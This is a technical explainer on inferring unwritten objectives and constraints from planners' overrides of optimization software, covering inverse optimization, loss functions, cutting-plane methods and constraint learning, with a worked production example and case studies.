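# Learning hidden objectives and constraints from human overrides of machine-generated decisions

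## What an override reveals about an optimization model

Mathematical optimization uses calculation to pick the best of many possible decisions. Companies use it to route trucks, plan factory production, roster staff and place servers in data centers. An analyst describes the problem in equations and inequalities, a program called a solver finds the best answer, and the software recommends it to a planner. Planners often override the recommendation, replacing it with a different decision. For example, a dispatcher might keep some trucks away from one stretch of forest, or a factory planner might even out a month that looks too busy. The person usually knows something that is missing from the written problem, and researchers have developed several families of methods for inferring it, mostly from the overrides alone.

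### A plan with no motors

The written problem is a *formulation*, and it has three parts. *Decision variables* are the quantities that someone has to choose. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize. *Constraints* are conditions that every permitted decision must satisfy. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, the paper that introduces a repair system of that name, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A manufacturer chooses how many motors to produce (x) and how many machines to assemble (y). The formulation is:

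maximize 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, with x and y whole numbers, zero or more.

A motor scores 2 and a machine scores 5. The two inequalities represent limits on production capacity and handling. Thirteen plans satisfy all the conditions and make up the *feasible region*. The best plan, (0, 3), has no motors and three machines and scores 15.

Every expression here is linear, meaning that each variable is multiplied only by a fixed number, never by another variable. A linear formulation whose variables may take fractional values is a *linear program*. If some of them must be whole numbers, it is a *mixed-integer linear program*, or MILP. The difference matters even in this small example, where the best plan would be three and a third machines if fractions were allowed. Whole-number variables can also express yes-or-no choices (1 if a truck visits a site, 0 if it doesn't),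 which is why so many practical planning problems are MILPs.

The user changes the recommended plan, (0, 3), to (2, 2) because each machine needs a motor and the recommended plan makes none. The model was missing this constraint, x ≥ y. It would have removed four of the thirteen plans, including the recommended one, and (2, 2) has the highest score of the remaining nine, 14.

The user's change therefore lowers the plan's score on the formulation's objective by one point. An analyst who looked only at scores could log this override as a mistake, but the score is lower because the plan follows a rule that the company has to obey. The override alone isn't enough to identify that rule, because other constraints, or different numbers in the objective, would also make (2, 2) the best plan. Inferring x ≥ y from (2, 2) requires knowing what motors and machines are.

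### Why nobody wrote the rule down

The rules missing from an optimization model tend to be ones that the people involved never thought of as rules. In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) describes a production-planning project at a very large manufacturer, where supply planners kept track of contracts that came with unwritten informal understandings. The project's first formulation maximized only profit margin, so it swung production from one program to another month by month. Planners had always smoothed out those swings by hand. They considered this common sense rather than a second objective, and as they put it, "You cannot jerk a plant around like that."

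Other knowledge is hard to turn into numbers. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out to learn what planners at a plant of the chemical company Dow were trying to achieve, and they list the reasons a planning objective can be missing. Some costs are hidden, such as the effect of wear and tear on a plant's reliability. Planners allow for uncertain demand that the formulation leaves out. Nobody has settled how cost ranks against throughput, flexibility and customer satisfaction. A decision at one plant affects the rest of the supply network, so the right choice there can look odd when that plant is viewed alone. Sometimes the documentation doesn't exist. When the researchers interviewed a Dow planner, drawing up a list of considerations was fairly easy, but how much weight each one got stayed unclear.

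Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* that new rules and preferences also emerge in log trucking, for a season or permanently, while the software's constraints stay as programmed. Bayani, Adulyasak and Rousseau (2024) point out in *Learning and modeling implicit constraints in optimization models through decision trees* that rules can differ between business units of the same firm. Such differences are a commercial problem for vendors who sell one generic formulation to many customers. Hewitt and Frejinger (2020) address this problem in *Data-driven optimization model customization*, because tailoring the formulation to each customer is slow and expensive, and one-off versions are poorly suited to software rented out over the cloud.

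Constraints can also stay in force long after the reason for them is gone. DeJans calls these "ghost constraints". He once watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes honoring a supplier's minimum order from an agreement that had expired two quarters earlier. Anyone who learned rules from that planner's decisions would have learned the expired minimum along with the rules that still applied.

People correct the plan and leave the formulation alone mostly because the plan is the part they can change. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that planners rarely have the modeling skills to edit a formulation, and Bayani and colleagues add that companies often lack the resources or budget to keep customizing the software. The planner therefore fixes the plan under time pressure, and the same fault returns the next time the software runs.

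Analysts traditionally learn a planner's objectives and constraints by asking, which takes many conversations and much trial and error. They also have to know what to ask about. The benchmark *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested AI agents that had to question a simulated operator before making a plan. Many of their first plans were infeasible, whereas agents that received the operator's full notes at the start commonly produced feasible ones. This is only indirect evidence about interviews with people, because the operator was a program and the agents' instructions about revising plans differed between the two conditions. Still, it fits what practitioners report. Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, who built planning software for Microsoft, write in *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2025) that in practice no "clean" description of the objectives and constraints exists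 for anyone to translate.

### What the record of an override contains

Each use of the software produces a record, which Bouscary and colleagues write as (d, x⁰, x*). The case data d are the numbers that vary between uses, such as demands and capacities. The software recommends the decision x⁰, and the person chooses x*. In the motor example, d contains the capacity of 10 and the handling limit of 4, x⁰ is (0, 3) and x* is (2, 2). If the person accepts the recommendation, x* equals x⁰. Months of use produce many records with different case data and, ideally, the same unwritten rule behind the person's choices.

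Learning from such a record requires an assumption about why people make changes. Bouscary and colleagues assume that an override expresses a strict preference. The recommendation is the default, so a person departs from it only if it is forbidden or strictly worse than the alternative. This idea predates the literature on overrides. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studied search engines and recommendation services, and modeled a user's correction by the inequality U(d, x*) > U(d, x⁰), where U is the value that the user places on a result and is hidden from the system. In this model, x* must be better than x⁰ but need not be the best decision available. For example, a user of the motor software who changed (0, 3) to (3, 1) would have fixed the shortage of motors without finding the best plan.

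They checked the inequality on recorded searches by 16 students. They built a corrected ranking from each student's clicks by moving the clicked results to the top, then used human assessors' relevance scores to compare it with the original. The corrected ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks implied no change. The preferences stayed accurate even when the experimenters showed students the results in reverse order. These results are encouraging, but clicking a search result is far more casual than rewriting a schedule, so the error rate can't be carried over to planning.

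Analysts could also learn from plans that experts made without a recommendation, which Dow's records include. Such a plan shows what the expert chose but not what the expert rejected, so the analyst has to assume that it was at least close to the best of all feasible plans.

A different tradition, *constraint acquisition*, learns from examples labeled as valid or invalid solutions. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a tool of this type. Valid examples are much more informative than invalid ones, because a valid example eliminates every candidate constraint it violates, while an invalid one shows only that it breaks some constraint, without showing which. Neither label shows which of two valid plans is better, so this evidence helps identify constraints but reveals almost nothing about the objective. Some systems in the same tradition query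 a user who knows the problem but can't state its constraints.

Overrides have an advantage over both because they supply a rejected decision and a preferred one for the same case. The rejected decision is the plan that the current formulation ranks above all others, rather than an arbitrary bad example, and the formulation's errors do damage when they affect which plan ranks first. An override does not show whether the person considered the recommendation impossible or merely worse than the alternative.

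Microsoft's experience shows the value of recording more about each override. Baxi and colleagues built software that recommends where in a data center to put incoming racks of servers. Managers accept or reject each recommendation, and the software stores both the recommended and the final placement. After an early pilot, the team added a form where managers could give a reason for each rejection, such as an engineering group's needs, the balance of power across devices, or space that someone had already reserved. The engineering groups' requirements were the largest fixable complaint. After the team added them to the formulation in early 2023, the incidence of such rejections fell from over 40% to under 20%, and total rejections also fell. Acceptance of the recommendations rose from 35% in April 2023 to over 60% in July, partly because managers were growing used to the tool. The final placements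 also showed that managers often kept the recommended room when they rejected the exact position, so they disagreed with the software less than the rejection count suggests.

Here people supplied the reasons and people rewrote the formulation. The methods in this literature mostly have to make do with (d, x⁰, x*).

### Recurring rules and one-off disruptions

Suppose the manufacturer normally buys its motors from a supplier, and the supplier's truck broke down that day. The user would have made the same override, from (0, 3) to (2, 2), but it would be wrong to infer x ≥ y from it.

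Abdellaoui and colleagues use this distinction to define the scope of their work. Some differences between the recommended plan and the executed one come from operational rules that planners apply systematically. Others come from disruptions such as a closed road, a broken machine or a sudden change in demand. Disruptions are random and specific to one occasion, so the right response is to solve that day's problem again with the new facts. Adding a disruption to the formulation as a permanent constraint would distort later plans.

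In principle, repetition distinguishes a rule from an emergency, since a rule applies again whenever a similar case arises, but the records may be too muddled to show this. The researchers had 48 months of weekly plans from a Canadian forestry company with about 110 trucks, more than 900 forest blocks and 50 mills. The company's planners adjusted plans continuously, didn't always log their changes, and didn't distinguish rules from emergencies. The researchers concluded that the executed plans could not be used as training data.

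The researchers simulated overrides using five rules of the kinds that the planners said they applied most often. For example, certain trucks may not visit a certain block, certain mills take no deliveries after a set hour, and only one of two groups of mills may receive wood in the morning. For each week, the researchers imposed a rule on the software's optimal plan and solved again, keeping the new plan close to the original. The planners reviewed the resulting plans and confirmed that they were realistic. However, the simulated overrides leave out disruptions such as road closures, so doing well on them does not show that a method can distinguish a rule from a disruption.

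Faulty data are a third source of overrides. Early versions of Baxi and colleagues' software sometimes recommended rows that someone had already reserved, because the reservation had never reached the database. A manager who rejects such a placement does not reveal a rule missing from the model.

### What can be wrong, and what counts as a repair

If neither a disruption nor a data fault explains an override, the error lies in some part of the formulation. Bouscary and colleagues classify errors by the part affected, and most of the examples below come from their test problems.

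| Part of the formulation | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong weight or a missing term | The formulation counts the computing requests served, while users care about the total demand served |
| Constraint | A missing condition | Two particular employees can never work on the same day |
| Constraint | A wrong number, or a condition that doesn't belong | The formulation understates what a facility can handle and so excludes good plans |
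| Variable | A missing quantity | A delivery company dislikes routes over a certain length, and no variable marks a route as long |
| Variable type | Fractions where only whole numbers make sense | The motor formulation without its whole-number requirement recommends three and a third machines |

If a constraint is too tight or doesn't belong, the person's chosen plan may visibly violate it. If a constraint is missing or the objective is misjudged, there is no violation to see, because the chosen plan is permitted and only scores lower than the recommended one, as (2, 2) does.

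Missing variables are the most awkward case. In the delivery example, the company minimizes total distance plus a penalty for each route longer than D miles, but the formulation includes only the distance. To add the penalty, an analyst needs a new yes-or-no variable for each vehicle, a constraint that forces the variable to 1 when the route exceeds D, and a new term in the objective with a weight to estimate. The new variable is *auxiliary*, meaning that it helps express the penalty but doesn't appear in the overrides, which contain only routes. Errors can also occur together, so a single repair may have to change several parts of the formulation.

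A repair must explain the overrides already on record, so the repaired formulation should rank each person's choice at or near the top and above the plan that the person rejected. It must also give the right decisions in new cases, which is harder. A constraint that only banned the plan (0, 3) would fully meet the first requirement but fail the second, because on a day when capacity rose from 10 to 13, the software would recommend four machines and no motors. Simonis likewise asks that a learned set of constraints transfer to new input data, contain nothing superfluous, and have an explanation that someone unfamiliar with modeling languages can understand.

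The last demand has a practical use. Somebody at the factory can read x ≥ y and confirm it immediately. They can also read a recovered minimum-order constraint, remember that the contract behind it ran out two quarters ago, and remove it.

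## How inverse optimization infers an objective from decisions

A user who changes (0, 3) to (2, 2) might value machines less, relative to motors, than the software does, rather than be following an unwritten rule. Inverse optimization starts from this possibility. The analyst assumes that the person is solving an optimization problem, takes its constraints as known, and infers the weights in the objective from the decision. The field dates from the early 1990s, and its methods inspired the numerical part of the repair system that Bouscary and colleagues built.

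### The forward and inverse problems

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, their survey of the field, begin with a *forward problem*, the optimization problem that the analyst assumes the decision-maker is solving. With a linear objective, it has the form:

maximize c·z, subject to z ∈ X(d).

Here z is a decision and X(d) is the feasible region for the case data d. The score c·z is the sum of the quantities in z, each multiplied by its weight in c. In the motor example, z is the pair (x, y) and c is (2, 5).

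The software knows c and looks for z. The *inverse problem* swaps the two, so that the analyst knows the decision x* and looks for weights that explain it. A set of weights c explains x* perfectly if

c·x* ≥ c·z for every z in X(d).

Chan and colleagues' general version also allows unknown numbers in the constraints, but most of the literature estimates only the objective.

In the motor example, (2, 2) has twelve feasible alternatives, but only the three at the other corners of the region, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), matter, because a linear score always reaches its best value at some corner. If the objective is c₁x + c₂y, then (2, 2) scores at least as well as (0, 3) only when 2c₁ + 2c₂ is at least 3c₂, so c₂ can be at most 2c₁. The comparison with (4, 0) requires c₂ to be at least c₁. The comparison with (0, 0) adds no further restriction.

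The user's choice is therefore optimal exactly when c₂/c₁ is between 1 and 2, inclusive, leaving aside the case where both weights are zero. The original weights have a ratio of 2.5, which is outside this range. Someone who thinks a machine is worth one and a half motors would make this override even if the model were missing no constraints. At a ratio of 2, the rejected plan (0, 3) scores the same as (2, 2), so an analyst who believes the user strictly preferred (2, 2) has to exclude that ratio. At a ratio of 1, (3, 1) and (4, 0) score the same as (2, 2).

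### Making one decision exactly optimal

The earliest inverse optimization methods required an objective that fit the observed decisions perfectly. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) traces the idea to Burton and Toint (1992), who sought to infer the travel costs people perceived on a road network from the routes they took. Burton and Toint's method looked for costs that would make each observed route the cheapest. It compared each route with every alternative, which is practical only if someone can list the alternatives.

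Usually many sets of weights fit, so classical inverse optimization picks the one closest to a prior estimate. Suppose the prior estimate is (2, 5) and closeness is the total change in the two weights. The smallest change that makes (2, 2) optimal raises the value of a motor from 2 to 2.5. But then (2, 2) and (0, 3) both score 15, and the solver might well recommend (0, 3) again. The smallest change generally has this problem because it stops at the edge of the permitted range, where another plan ties. To make the rejected plan score strictly lower, the analyst has to require a margin between the two scores.

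Ahuja and Orlin (2001) made the method practical for linear programs by showing that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program, which a solver handles easily. They replaced the long list of alternatives with a short certificate of optimality. At an optimal corner, the objective's weights must be a combination, with nonnegative multipliers, of the coefficients of the constraints that hold with equality there. In the motor example, both limits hold with equality at (2, 2), since 2·2 + 3·2 = 10 and 2 + 2 = 4. The weights (c₁, c₂) must therefore equal λ₁(2, 3) + λ₂(1, 1) with λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0, so c₂/c₁ is between 1 and 1.5.

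That range is too narrow because it assumes the factory can build fractions of a machine. Under that assumption, (2, 2) has to beat (0, 3⅓), which is harder than beating (0, 3). A user whose ratio is 1.8 would be right to choose (2, 2) in whole numbers, but the certificate would rule that ratio out.

Mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) have no equally short certificate of optimality. Chan and colleagues describe a certificate by Schaefer (2009) that works for problems whose variables are all integers, but it can need exponentially many variables and constraints. Wang (2009) went back to comparing the decision with its alternatives, but generated the alternatives only as needed.

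Perfect fit suits design problems, where someone sets prices or incentives to make a desired decision the best one, but it works less well for records of human decisions. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) give three reasons why there may be no single set of weights that explains every record. The data may contain measurement errors, people may not make the best decision, and the forward problem may have the wrong form.

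### Two ways to measure a bad fit

Data-driven inverse optimization allows an imperfect fit. It uses a loss function to measure how badly candidate weights fit each record, then looks for the weights with the smallest total loss. Most of the literature uses one of two loss functions.

*Decision loss* is the distance between the person's decision and the decision that the candidate weights would recommend:

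decision loss = the smallest ‖x* − ẑ‖ over all ẑ that are optimal under c.

*Suboptimality loss* compares scores instead of decisions. It is the amount by which the best feasible decision beats the person's decision under the candidate objective:

suboptimality loss = (the largest c·z over all z in X(d)) − c·x*.

Under the original objective 2x + 5y, the suboptimality loss is 15 − 14 = 1. The decision loss is the distance from (2, 2) to (0, 3), about 2.24. The two losses behave very differently as the value of a machine changes while a motor stays at 2:

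| Value of a machine, c₂ | Best plan | Suboptimality loss | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 4.1 | (0, 3) | 0.1 | 2.24 |
| 5 | (0, 3) | 1 | 2.24 |
| 8 | (0, 3) | 4 | 2.24 |

Decision loss is the more natural measure, since the analyst wants to predict decisions, but it is harder to minimize. It jumps as c₂ passes 4 and then stays flat, so a search that starts at 8 has no slope to follow. Suboptimality loss falls steadily as c₂ moves from 8 to 4. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, point out that suboptimality loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one, while decision loss is neither convex nor smooth.

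Decision loss also creates a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses the weights. The lower level contains one forward problem for each record, and the analyst has to solve all of them to evaluate one choice of weights. If the forward problems are linear programs, optimality conditions like Ahuja and Orlin's can replace the lower level and leave a single-level problem. This doesn't work for MILPs. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative reformulation, but it multiplies unknowns by each other, keeps the whole-number variables, and quickly requires too much computation as records accumulate. Aswani and colleagues proved that minimizing decision loss is NP-hard in general even when the forward problems are convex, so no known method is fast on every instance.

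Suboptimality loss has a different flaw, which is that dividing all the weights by the same number greater than one can lower the loss without changing any recommendation. For example, changing (2, 5) to (0.2, 0.5) cuts the loss from 1 to 0.1. If both weights are zero, every plan scores zero, so no plan beats the user's and the loss is zero whatever the data. Only the ratios between weights affect decisions, and Gupta and Zhang show that any positive multiple of a set of weights that fits also fits.

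The analyst therefore has to rule out the all-zero objective by fixing the scale. The table does this by holding the value of a motor at 2. Another common choice is to require the weight vector to have length 1, but the permitted weights then form a curved surface, which makes the problem nonconvex again. A third option is to divide the loss by the best score. Under the original objective, the user's plan then scores about 7% below the best plan at any scale.

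### Adding better plans one at a time

Holani and colleagues minimize total suboptimality loss with a *cutting-plane algorithm*, which builds on Wang's. They write the problem in terms of costs, but the version for scores is the same with the signs reversed. Each record i gets an allowance εᵢ, and the weights must satisfy

c·z − c·xᵢ* ≤ εᵢ for every feasible alternative z.

The aim is to make the allowances as small as possible. All of these inequalities are linear in the weights, so if there were only a few alternatives, this would be an ordinary linear program. A realistic routing problem has far too many to list. The algorithm begins with none of them and adds only the ones that turn out to matter:

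1. Fit the weights, using only the inequalities collected so far.
2. Solve the forward problem for each record with those weights.
3. If the solution scores higher than the person's decision, add it to that record's list of alternatives, which creates a new inequality.
4. Repeat until no record yields a better plan, or until a limit on the number of rounds.

In the motor example, fix c₁ at 2 and start c₂ at the software's value, 5. The forward problem returns (0, 3), which scores 15 against 14 for the user's plan, so the algorithm adds the inequality c₂ − 4 ≤ ε. Any c₂ up to 4 now fits with no loss. If the fitting step picks 1, the forward problem returns (4, 0), which scores 8 against 6 for the user's plan, and the algorithm adds 4 − 2c₂ ≤ ε. Only values from 2 to 4 now fit with no loss. If the next pick is 3, the user's plan scores 10, no plan scores higher, and the algorithm stops.

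The algorithm needed only two of the twelve alternatives to recover the full range of ratios from 1 to 2. The first was the recommendation that the user had rejected, so an override supplies one useful inequality before any computation. The new inequalities restrict only the weights, so all previously feasible plans remain feasible.

The algorithm always finishes if the feasible regions are bounded, because each has a finite number of corners, but in the worst case it visits all of them. Chan and colleagues report that Bodur and colleagues (2022) sped up this type of algorithm by searching for alternatives near the recorded decision, which are often sufficient. For problems with only whole-number variables, *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) gives bounds on the number of steps to an exact fit. The exponential part of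 these bounds depends only on the number of unknown weights.

When records contradict each other, no weights can make every decision optimal, so some allowances stay above zero. The stopping rule should therefore test whether any plan beats the person's by more than the allowance. Holani and colleagues' published version tests only whether any plan beats the person's at all, so on contradictory records it would keep going until the limit on rounds.

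An analyst can also update the weights after each override instead of refitting them to the whole history. In a method by Bärmann and colleagues (2018) that Chan and colleagues describe, the update is

new c = old c + η(x* − x⁰),

where x⁰ is the software's recommendation under the current weights and η is a small step size. The user's override has two more motors and one machine fewer than the recommendation. With η = 0.25, the weights move from (2, 5) to (2.5, 4.75), and (2, 2) now beats (0, 3) by 14.5 to 14.25. The average loss falls toward zero as records accumulate, provided that every decision is optimal under one fixed objective. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) develops this approach for whole-number problems, with a limit on the total number of mistakes.

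### What more data can guarantee

Aswani and colleagues distinguish two desirable properties of an estimate of the weights. It has *estimation consistency* if it converges to the true weights as the number of records grows. It has *risk consistency* if its prediction error converges to the lowest error that any weights could achieve. Risk consistency is a sensible goal even when the forward problem has the wrong form.

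They proved that minimizing squared decision loss gives estimation consistency for convex forward problems, under several conditions. The errors in the recorded decisions must average zero and be independent of the case data. Different weights must also lead to different decisions in some share of cases. This second condition fails in the motor example if capacity and handling limits never change, because ratios of 1.2 and 1.8 then produce the same plan every day. The risk consistency guarantee is weaker for linear objectives than for strictly convex ones.

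The same paper proved that two earlier methods, which minimize a form of suboptimality, can converge to the wrong weights when decisions are noisy. Noise changes the decisions, but these methods measure its effect on the score. Under 2x + 5y, leaving out one machine lowers the score by five points and leaving out one motor lowers it by two, so the methods treat the first error as larger even though each decision is off by one item. For linear objectives, one of the two methods is identical to minimizing suboptimality loss.

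The loss with the guarantee is hard to minimize, and the easier one can give the wrong answer however much data there is. Aswani and colleagues' most direct algorithm tries a grid of candidate weights, which they consider workable for up to about five unknowns. As a compromise, Li and colleagues subtract a small smoothing term from the forward objective, so that the best decision is unique and changes gradually with the weights. The resulting loss is smooth, it is convex for linear objectives, and a low value limits the decision error. However, their analysis covers only convex constraints, as do Aswani and colleagues' theorems, so neither applies to MILPs.

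For MILPs, analysts in practice minimize suboptimality loss and then check the decisions separately. In a simulated shift-assignment problem, for example, Holani and colleagues' fitted formulation had an average scaled suboptimality loss of 0.11% but a decision loss of 5.54%. Many rosters had nearly the same score, so the planner's roster could be almost optimal under the formulation even when a different roster scored best.

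The assumption that errors average zero is also doubtful for planning records. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) gives an argument for the linear case. If the best plan is unique, every other feasible plan scores lower. When all the recorded plans are feasible, as is likely if a company carried them out, errors can only reduce the score, so they can't average zero unless there are none. The average of the recorded plans then converges to something other than the true best plan, and the estimate may also converge to the wrong answer.

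The guarantees are much better when the decisions contain no errors. For this case, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* that the error on new cases has a bound proportional to the number of unknown weights divided by the number of records. Doubling the number of records therefore halves the bound, and no estimator of the type they study can improve on that rate.

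Imitating people may also be the wrong goal if they make mistakes. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) looks for weights under which the best decision is better than the person's in every component that the objective measures. In five experiments, each run with several optimization methods, the paper's modified suboptimality loss came closer to this goal than the ordinary loss in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and experiment.

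### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same problem for sequences of actions. Its forward problem is usually a *Markov decision process*, in which each action earns a reward and also affects, with some probability, the situation the person faces next. The analyst observes the actions and looks for rewards that would make them optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), as Chan and colleagues explain, chose rewards that made each observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. The all-zero answer is a problem here too, and infinitely many other reward functions share the same best behavior, even after the analyst fixes the scale. The main difference between the fields is that inverse reinforcement learning models how one action changes the options for the next, while inverse optimization typically models a single decision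 with many interdependent parts and states its constraints explicitly. Inverse reinforcement learning also often represents the rewards with a neural network that is hard to interpret. It suits a dispatcher who redirects trucks one by one as calls come in, while inverse optimization suits a planner who rewrites next week's schedule.

### When no objective fits

The user was following the rule x ≥ y, but a change in the objective easily explains the motor override too. More records from the same user show that this explanation is wrong. Suppose the capacity on a second day is 13 instead of 10, and the user again chooses (2, 2), the best plan that satisfies the rule. Without the rule, four machines and no motors would now be feasible, and (2, 2) would be optimal only if c₂/c₁ were exactly 1. On a third day, the capacity is 10 again, the handling limit is 5 instead of 4, and the user still chooses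 (2, 2). Without the rule, the ratio would now have to lie between 1.5 and 2, so no single ratio explains both days.

No objective fits the decisions on both days. If c₁ stays at 2, any c₂ from 2 to 3 gives the smallest total suboptimality loss over the three days, which is 2. With c₂ set to 2.5 as a compromise, the formulation's recommendations are (2, 2) on the first day, four machines and no motors on the second, and five motors and no machines on the third. The user has been perfectly consistent, but an analyst who looked only at the loss could conclude that the decisions were noisy. This is the third source of misfit on Aswani and colleagues' list, a forward problem with the wrong form, and collecting more records doesn't fix it.

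Holani and colleagues found the same effect in a larger simulation. Their planner maximized total return across 15 products and three facilities, but never made more than five products at one facility. They first fitted a formulation without this limit and with three possible goals: total return, return per unit, and a measure of throughput. After 500 training cases, all three weights were 1.00, although the planner maximized only total return. They then added candidate limits on the number of products, each with its own weight in the objective. The weight on total return rose to 48.80 while the other two stayed at 1.00, and the error on new cases fell below 0.005. The formulation without a limit had much larger errors whenever the limit was tight.

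They also tested the approach on real Amazon delivery routes, using 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. They scored each predicted route on how far it departed from the driver's, so lower is better. Routes based on distance alone scored 0.0633. Learning the drivers' perceived travel costs between zones reduced this to 0.0571, and adding rewards for staying within a group of related zones reduced it to 0.0533. Drivers tended to finish one group before starting the next. With travel costs alone, the predicted routes still crossed between the larger groups at least 24% more often than the drivers did.

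## How hidden constraints are learned as explicit rules

The user in the motor example was following a rule, so no pair of weights explained all three days. An analyst who suspects this can keep the objective at 2x + 5y and look for a missing constraint instead. The first day alone is not enough to identify that constraint. Of the thirteen feasible plans, only the rejected (0, 3) scores more than the user's 14 points, so any constraint that permits (2, 2) and forbids (0, 3) explains the override. Both "make at least one motor" and "assemble at most two machines" do this.

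An accepted decision shows one thing the person allows, but not how far the permitted region extends beyond it. The analyst can therefore draw the boundary anywhere between the accepted decisions and the forbidden ones, and the records contain few forbidden ones. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, add that an analyst can make any decision optimal by tailoring the constraints to it. A suboptimality loss near zero is therefore much weaker evidence for a constraint than for a set of weights when the constraints are known.

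Learning constraints is also harder computationally. When the constraints are known, each feasible alternative gives one linear inequality on the weights. If they are unknown, each alternative must either score no higher than the person's decision or break some constraint, and the analyst doesn't know which. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) notes that learning constraints leads to nonconvex problems, which is why most researchers have learned only objectives.

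### The smallest and largest regions that fit

*Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2020) works out how far the boundary of the feasible region can move. The method takes a set of accepted decisions for a linear program with a known objective, along with any constraints the analyst already trusts. It returns new linear constraints that permit every accepted decision and make the best-scoring one optimal.

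The smallest region that meets these requirements is the convex hull of the accepted decisions, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The largest contains every decision that the trusted constraints allow and that scores no better than the best accepted one. Infinitely many regions lie between the two, and all of them fit the data perfectly.

If (2, 2) is the only accepted plan, the smallest region is that single plan, and the largest comes from adding the constraint 2x + 5y ≤ 14. This constraint explains the override by ruling out every plan that scores higher than the user's. Suppose the capacity later rises to 15 and the handling limit to 6. A user who needs a motor for every machine would now choose (3, 3), which scores 21, but software with the 14-point cap would still recommend (2, 2).

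The cap is useful for computation, though. Once the analyst adds it as a known constraint, the best accepted decision is optimal whatever other constraints the method learns, and the difficult optimality conditions drop out. The remaining problem is:

minimize F(A, b), subject to aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ for every new constraint i and every accepted decision xᵏ.

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the unknown numbers in constraint i, and A and b collect them for all the constraints. A scaling condition rules out all-zero coefficients. Every region that satisfies these conditions fits the data equally well, so the choice among them depends only on the loss F.

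If the analyst has a prior belief about the constraints, the loss F measures how far the learned numbers are from the believed ones. The method then changes the believed constraints just enough to permit every accepted decision. It never tightens a constraint that is too loose, so if the believed constraints already permit every accepted decision, it returns them unchanged. This is a serious limitation for learning from overrides, because the obvious prior is the software's current formulation, which is too loose when a rule is missing.

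For analysts without a prior belief, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh compare four other losses:

| Loss | What it minimizes | Result in small two-dimensional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Nothing, since F is always zero | An arbitrary region that fits |
| Adjacency | The total distance between decisions and constraints | The same line, repeated for every constraint |
| Fairness | Differences between decisions in their total distance from the constraints | Constraints spread around the decisions |
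| Compactness | The distance from each decision to its nearest constraint | A boundary close to the outermost decisions |

They tried a combination of fairness and compactness on 100 daily food records covering 26 foods. The known constraints were eight nutritional limits, and the method learned 30 more. With only the nutritional limits, the diet with the most protein included over nine servings of juice and six of sausage. Adding the learned constraints made this diet more varied and reduced its average distance from the recorded days from 30.5 to 15.2. For the diet with the least sodium, the distance fell from 19.0 to 14.5.

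These results are weaker than they look because the researchers measured the distance to the same 100 days they had used for fitting. Constraints drawn tightly around those days will keep the recommendations close to them. The cap also means no recommended diet can contain more protein than the highest-protein day recorded.

### Adding rejected plans

A rejected plan gives the analyst a point outside the feasible region. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's later method uses both accepted and rejected plans, again with a known objective, and allows curved constraints as long as the feasible region is convex. Every accepted plan must satisfy all the constraints, and every rejected plan must break at least one. The analyst doesn't know in advance which constraint a rejected plan breaks, so the method adds a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a constraint with a rejected plan. It needs at most one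 constraint for each rejected plan, plus one to make the best accepted plan optimal.

Many boundaries still separate the two groups. To choose among them, Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi maximize a *separation distance*:

separation distance = the sum, over all rejected plans, of the distance to the constraint that excludes the plan by the widest margin.

This pushes the boundary away from the rejected plans until it touches the accepted ones. In the motor example, with (2, 2) accepted and (0, 3) rejected, the line through (2, 2) that lies farthest from (0, 3) gives the constraint 2x − y ≥ 2. This constraint correctly forbids (0, 3), but it is too tight because it also forbids (1, 1), a valid plan to make one machine and its motor.

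The method also assumes that no rejected plan lies inside the convex hull of the accepted ones. This is reasonable if people reject only impossible plans. However, someone who overrides a recommendation may prefer another permitted plan, and the method would then treat the rejected plan as prohibited.

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tested the method on radiotherapy plans for breast cancer. Oncologists accept or reject plans at their own discretion, and none of the accepted plans in the data met all eight clinical guidelines. The method learned ten linear constraints on 14 measurements, mostly of radiation dose, from 60% of the plans. Of the remaining plans that satisfied the learned constraints, 98.4% were labeled "accepted", and 94.2% of the accepted plans satisfied the constraints.

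However, the 105 plans came from only five real ones, four accepted and one rejected. The researchers made 20 variations of each by randomly changing the dose by up to 20%, and gave every variation the label of its original. They then split the plans at random, so most plans in the test set came from the same originals as plans in the training set. The experiment shows that ten constraints can separate variations of one rejected plan from variations of four accepted ones, but it provides little evidence of how well the constraints would work for a sixth patient.

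### Regions that change with the case data

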